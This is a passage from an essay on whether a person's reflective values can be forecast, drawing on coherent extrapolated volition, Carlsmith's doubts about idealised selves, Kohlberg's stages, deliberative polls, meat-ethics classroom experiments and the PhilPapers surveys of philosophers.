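Weighing everything together also relies on assumptions. Someone has to decide what counts as one argument. If the argument at +1 comes in two versions and Ben counts them separately, the average rises from 0 to 0.25. They also have to decide whether his starting view should be included in the average and whether all the arguments are equally good. Sometimes the order should matter, because a person may need to understand one argument before they can judge another.

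### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extended the idea of reflective values from one person to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of AI, wanted a goal that programmers could safely give to an extremely powerful AI system. He thought the system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. He thought programmers should not write their own moral principles into the system, because those principles might be wrong.

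Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

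Yudkowsky uses three terms for the ways in which such extrapolation can go wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is hard to predict | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wishes contradict one another | Fred will want a banana only if he doesn't get one |
| Distance | The wish would be hard to explain to the present person | Fred can't understand what his improved self wants, or why |

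The proposal allows for wishes that diverge. The system would act on wishes that are strong, clear and widely shared, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill people's lives with them.

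Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the system should leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should not guess. It should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about fixing in advance how much agreement each kind of action requires, because such rules might make it too hard for people to adopt better ones.)

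Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one humanity reaches, as long as the result is a good place to live. A forecaster asked for humanity's reflective values would then have no single answer to predict, even if a designer may be able to accept several good endpoints.

### Carlsmith's doubts about idealised values

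The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long regarded some version of this approach as his best guess about what makes things valuable, but he now doubts that any idealised self has final authority. In his view, the facts alone don't seem to determine the correct procedure for reflection. Someone who knew everything would still have to settle conflicts among their desires and decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

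A person's present views about how to reflect could determine the procedure for reflecting, but those views may conflict or be mistaken. For instance, someone might prefer a method that shuts out unwelcome facts. The procedure could instead come from the views the person would hold after reflecting well, but this is circular, because finding those views requires a definition of reflecting well. The person's later approval isn't enough to justify the procedure, since a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

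Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can predict what she would think after reading it, but she doesn't know whether the book would enlighten or corrupt her. So we could predict perfectly how a procedure would change someone and still not know whether it reveals their reflective values.

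He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect light, for reasons the actual Carlsmith can't understand. This self insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Under Yudkowsky's rule about distance, such a self would have more power to forbid than to command. The rule may prevent disasters, but it leaves open whether the galaxy-sized Carlsmith is right about what the actual one should value.

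Carlsmith thinks different idealised selves might agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, for example. Where they disagree, he treats them as possible advisers and thinks the actual person has to choose whom to trust. He compares his view to existentialism, because such a choice partly creates a person's values rather than just discovering them. If he is right, Ada may have no determinate reflective values on some questions until she chooses. A forecaster could still try to predict her choice, but that would be a forecast of her future values rather than her reflective ones.

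### What would make the target definite enough to forecast

To forecast what Ada would value on reflection, researchers have to specify which facts she learns, in what form and order, whom she talks to, how she settles conflicts and when she stops. They could then test, for example, where she ranks security after reading twelve briefings and discussing them for three days. Experiments on reflection do something similar. Nobody can run a procedure that takes a thousand years or requires complete knowledge. The best available evidence about where such a procedure would lead is whether her answer stays the same as researchers give her more time and information, though it could still change later.

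Forecasters should also check whether the answer survives reasonable changes to the procedure. Suppose researchers put many people through several acceptable procedures and score how much each person values security afterwards. They could then calculate

definiteness = B ÷ (B + W)

where B is the variance between people's average scores, and W is the variance in one person's scores from one procedure to another. If the standard deviation is 1 between people and 0.5 between procedures, definiteness is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and it makes sense to talk about Ada's reflective view of security. If both standard deviations are 1, definiteness falls to 0.5, and the choice of procedure matters as much as the person. In a population of people who all start where Ben does, it would be 0, because all the variation would come from the order of the arguments.

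In practice, a person's first procedure would affect the next, so researchers would have to assign similar people to different procedures and compare the groups. This would show how far apart the procedures move the group averages, but it could miss differences that cancel out within a group.

The result also depends on which procedures count as acceptable. Almost everyone would exclude brainwashing, but people could reasonably disagree about Carlsmith's novel. Forecasters can't settle that disagreement by collecting more data about Ada, so they should state which procedures they include and report a range of answers if the procedures give different results. Ghenis proposes forecasting how values will develop instead of idealising them. This avoids the choice of procedure, but a forecast of what Ada will value at 60 has to reflect any mistakes she makes before then.

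## What happens to people's values when they do reflect

Researchers have studied reflection over periods ranging from an hour to twenty years. They have interviewed boys as they grew up, briefed voters for a weekend, given students an hour's lesson on a moral question, and surveyed philosophers who have thought about such questions for decades. If reflection changes most people's values in the same direction, a forecaster could say something about Ada's reflective values without knowing much about Ada. The evidence for such a pattern would be most convincing if someone had predicted the direction beforehand, and if the people whose values changed still agreed with their new views later.

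### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made the strongest claim of this kind. Jean Piaget had found that children's moral thinking changes between the ages of about 10 and 12. Kohlberg suspected that it keeps changing, and interviewed adolescents as well as children. According to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), Kohlberg's core sample was 72 boys, and he identified six stages in their answers, but only the first three have much in common with Piaget's.

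In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it, and why. A person's stage depends on the reason they give, so people at any stage can answer yes or no.

| Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | People will blame him if she dies | He will go to prison |
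| 2 | One's own interests and fair exchange | He needs her | Prison would cost him more than he gains |
| 3 | Being a good person in others' eyes | A good husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
| 4 | Law and social order | He promised to care for her | Society fails if people break laws when it suits them |
| 5 | Rights and fair agreements | Her right to life outweighs a right to property | He should use fair procedures to change the rules |
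| 6 | Universal principles of justice | Anyone, not knowing whose life was at stake, would put life first | Others may need the drug just as badly |

Kohlberg held that people go through the stages in order and don't go back, and that each stage deals with moral problems better than the one before. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues tested the order in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They interviewed 58 boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, every three or four years for twenty years. Nobody skipped a stage, and participants moved backward between one interview and the next only about 4% of the time. Few of the men reached Stage 5, and Stage 6 was so rare that the team stopped scoring it.

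None of the panel studies of adult values found people moving so uniformly. But Kohlberg did not entirely predict the result. Under an earlier scoring method, some students seemed to regress when they went to college, and Kohlberg responded by revising the stages and the scoring. The team then used interviews with seven of the boys in the study to develop the new scoring manual. During those twenty years the boys also finished school, found jobs and started families, and any of these, rather than reflection, might have changed how they reasoned.

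Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had based his theory on studies of boys and that girls then scored lower on it. She thought the scoring rewarded appeals to principle over concern for relationships. Later researchers disputed whether the sexes differ much. The charge of cultural bias has held up better. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from 27 countries found the early stages nearly everywhere, but no Stage 5 reasoning in any of the village or tribal societies. Perhaps people there had less occasion to think about constitutions and rights, or perhaps Kohlberg mistook the outlook of educated city-dwellers for the end point of moral development.

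The table shows the stages' main weakness for forecasting. Someone who correctly predicted that Ada would reach Stage 5 would know what kind of reason she would give, but not whether she would want Heinz to steal the drug. Her reasons may not even have produced her answer, since some participants in the choice-blindness experiments fluently gave reasons for opinions they had rejected.

James Rest replaced the interview with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank the considerations that bear on a dilemma. His group also gave up the idea that people move up one distinct stage at a time, and instead described a gradual shift from relying on existing rules and roles to asking whether those rules are justified. Scores rise with education, by about 0.8 standard deviations in a dozen studies that followed students through college. Courses built around discussing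 dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, while scores in comparison groups rose by 0.1.

So education and discussion push scores in a predictable direction, but it is less certain what the scores measure. In a 1983 experiment by Nicholas Emler and colleagues, right-wing students scored higher when they answered as they thought a left-wing radical would. Evidently they could already recognise "advanced" reasoning but had not been choosing it, which suggests that a high score partly reflects political outlook.

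Kohlberg's claim that later stages are better also implies that people should recognise them as better. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of different stages by their moral sophistication. The students' rankings confirmed the order Kohlberg's theory predicts. This is weak evidence that people endorse the later stages, because a reader can find an argument sophisticated and still think it wrong.

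### A weekend of deliberation

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree, and their answers are confidential. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method, wants to know what the public would think if it had the time and information to think properly, which is close to asking for the public's reflective views.

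The best-known recent example, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 only filled in questionnaires. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats had started at opposite extremes. The parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of them. Opinion shifted by about 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

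When researchers choose issues on which many people gave extreme answers, some answers will seem to moderate later, because a few were extreme by accident. This effect can't explain most of the moderation, because the control group's answers were subject to it too and hardly changed.

The direction of the changes seems to have been hard to predict. Much of the earlier research suggested that discussion would drive the parties further apart, and Fishkin and colleagues say that some of the results surprised them too. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report that participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects.

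Answers shifted more uniformly in a later poll on climate and energy. In 2021, 962 Americans deliberated online in 104 small groups with an automated moderator, and 661 others served as controls. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that the participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. The people who had been most sceptical moved furthest. On many questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to nuclear power. The control group's average did not change.

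This direction was easier to foresee, because the sceptics also came to agree more with factual statements about climate change. A forecaster who knew the science, and knew which participants doubted it, could have made a fair guess at whose opinions would change and in which direction. But the shift in factual beliefs also means that the participants may not have changed their values at all. Deliberative polls mostly measure opinions about policies, not values, and a woman who has always cared about her grandchildren's safety may support wind farms once she believes that climate change puts her grandchildren at risk.

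### Do people who deliberate come to agree?

*On a danger of deliberative democracy* warns that like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to one another, an effect called group polarisation. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random and giving them both sides of the argument. They seem to succeed, at least in that small groups across 21 such polls showed only a faint tendency to become more alike and no general tendency to move towards the nearer extreme. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on deliberation more broadly, which divided about evenly between those reporting more polarisation and those reporting less.

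One argument is that the spread of opinion is only part of what matters. In an invented example, three people rate a proposal from 0 to 10.

| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | After, if Ada and Cleo also trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The average and the spread are the same in both outcomes, but only in the second has anyone changed sides. Goyal and colleagues measure the difference with Kendall's rank correlation,

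τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

which ignores ties and is 1 for the first outcome and −1 for the second. They applied it to two online deliberations that Meta sponsored, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI, which together covered 32 countries and 7,871 people, including controls. Rank correlation was lower among people who deliberated than among controls on 97% of the questions in the first event and 93% in the second. The spread of opinion consistently shrank among the controls, who had done nothing but answer the same questions twice. Among those who deliberated, it shrank on some issues and grew on others. A researcher without a control group might have credited discussion with a convergence that repeating the survey produces by itself.

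People with extreme views also softened them slightly more if they deliberated. Here too the comparison with controls is essential. The measure of softening is the correlation between a person's first answer and their later change, with the sign reversed. If answers on two occasions correlate at r, with the same spread each time, it equals

softening = √((1 − r) ÷ 2)

With an r of 0.6, that is 0.45, even if nobody has changed their mind and the shortfall from 1 is all measurement error.

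The reshuffling makes a person's starting position a poorer guide to where they will finish. Some of it may depend on who else is in their group. In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues compared what each of 116 groups said with how its members' opinions later changed. Groups in which speakers expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, especially if the speakers gave good reasons. Whether their points were new made no similar difference. The study can't prove that the speeches caused the shifts, but if they did, two people with the same initial views could leave with different ones because they had been put in different groups.

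### Whether the new opinions last

By July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions. Fishkin and colleagues found that the remaining differences on policy seemed to disappear once they compared participants with the control group. Yet shortly before the presidential election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, which they think the weekend prompted. People who follow politics more closely may vote differently without any lasting change in their answers about particular policies. A year after the climate poll, participants who considered climate change important were also more likely to want a Democratic Congress, a link that was almost absent among controls.

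Fishkin and colleagues think participants returned to their old opinions because they forgot what they had learned and went back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter campaign, not because they reconsidered the new opinions and rejected them. If so, participants' answers at the end of the weekend are better evidence of their reflective views, though their answers ten months later are better evidence of what they will think in future.

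Participants may be unable to say whether they endorse a change in their views, because they haven't noticed it. In two deliberative events in Finland, people were most likely to realise that their opinion had changed if they had switched sides. People whose opinions had become more extreme did not recognise this, or would not admit it.

### An hour on the ethics of eating meat

To find out whether an argument changes what people do, which a questionnaire can't show, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at students' food purchases. In their first study, published in 2020, students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside either read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, or had a similar lesson on charitable giving. A few days later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed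 meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of the meat group's purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25%, while the charity group's did not change.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, half of whom also saw a film with footage from factory farms.

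| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 37% | 54% |
| Purchases containing meat, students who saw the film | 30% | 21% |
| Purchases containing meat, students who did not | 30% | 25% |
| Purchases containing meat, other students at the university | 31% | 30% |

The film made no detectable difference to opinions. The purchase results are less certain than the opinion results, because only 113 of the 730 students used the cards that recorded what they bought, and the fall among those who had not seen the film was barely significant.

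The researchers predicted the direction of the effect, and registered most of their predictions about purchases in advance. They chose the subject partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, so any effect would probably go one way. They note that students might move in both directions on a more controversial question. They also had reason to expect a change, because students' attitudes to eating meat are variable and unstable, as Schwitzgebel told Scientific American for *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*. An hour's lesson might change a conviction held since childhood much less. The assigned reading argued for only one side, though the discussion covered both.

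Students' responses varied. Among the 518 who answered both questionnaires, average agreement rose by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale. A forecaster who knew this average and predicted it for every student would have a skill of about 0.15, using the same formula as for the Polish migrants, F ÷ (F + n), where F is the square of the reported *t* of 9.67. Near the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. One teaching assistant recalled a student standing up and announcing that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

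Students' opinions were also only loosely connected to what they bought. After the lesson, 20% of purchases by students who thought eating meat was unethical included meat, compared with 26% of purchases by students who did not think so.

The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following the students for a year or more. They describe an experiment at Occidental College, also published in 2020, in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) summarises a longer study, with more than 100,000 meals, in which a lesson on meat and climate change cut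 meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The wider record is less encouraging, according to *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of 35 papers. A student who still eats less meat after three years may endorse the argument or may just have got used to the vegetarian menu, and the researchers in these studies didn't ask which.

### People who reflect for a living

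The participants in Dallas spent about 15 hours in total on the five topics, if each topic had one discussion and one session with experts. The students spent an hour or two on one topic. These results are weak evidence about the reflection philosophers imagine, because someone persuaded by an argument on the first day might reject it after hearing another in the tenth year. Professional philosophers are also far from this ideal, but they have spent years on such questions and practised spotting bad arguments.

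Philosophers' training doesn't seem to stop the order of examples from affecting their judgments. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using pairs of cases such as the trolley problem. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as other people's, and the order of the cases also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

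In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait and think about different versions of the case before answering. The order effect was no smaller for them, or for philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it. These philosophers' answers depended on their path, as Ben's did in the earlier example, even on questions many of them had thought about for years. The direction of an order effect is predictable only if we know which case a person will read first.

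Ethicists are more likely than other academics to think eating meat is wrong. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey in which almost 60% of ethics professors rated eating the meat of mammals as wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other subjects. The three groups were more alike in what they ate. Studying ethics may have changed the ethicists' opinions, or people who worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Philosophers were divided in a 2020 survey, in which 48% thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, 27% accepted eating other animal products but not meat, and 18% accepted neither. The question did not mention factory farming, which may explain why the answers differ so much from the consensus that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe.

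That survey was the second of its kind. In the first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) asked 931 philosophers 30 philosophical questions. They asked the same questions again in 2020, so they could compare the answers of people who took part both times. They measured the swing towards each position, which is the change in its share of support relative to the average share of all the options. Most swings among the same people were under 2 percentage points. The largest, 5.9 points, was towards leaving the trolley on its course. Virtue ethics, which puts good character first, gained 4.4 points, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, lost 4.0.

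Eleven more years of professional reflection did not move these philosophers far in any shared direction. Many of them may still have changed their minds, since switches in opposite directions cancel out. On some questions, departments even moved the opposite way from the philosophers who answered both surveys. For example, departments swung towards the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, while those philosophers swung against it. The most likely explanation is cohort replacement, since younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey joined the departments.

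Philosophers would have had trouble predicting these movements, since Bourget and Chalmers found that they were often wrong about how many of their colleagues held a view even at the time. No single moral theory seems to be winning either. In the larger 2020 sample, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology, which puts duties first, and 31% towards consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. Even if Ada would settle on one of these theories after reflecting for long enough, we can't learn which one from how many philosophers hold each.
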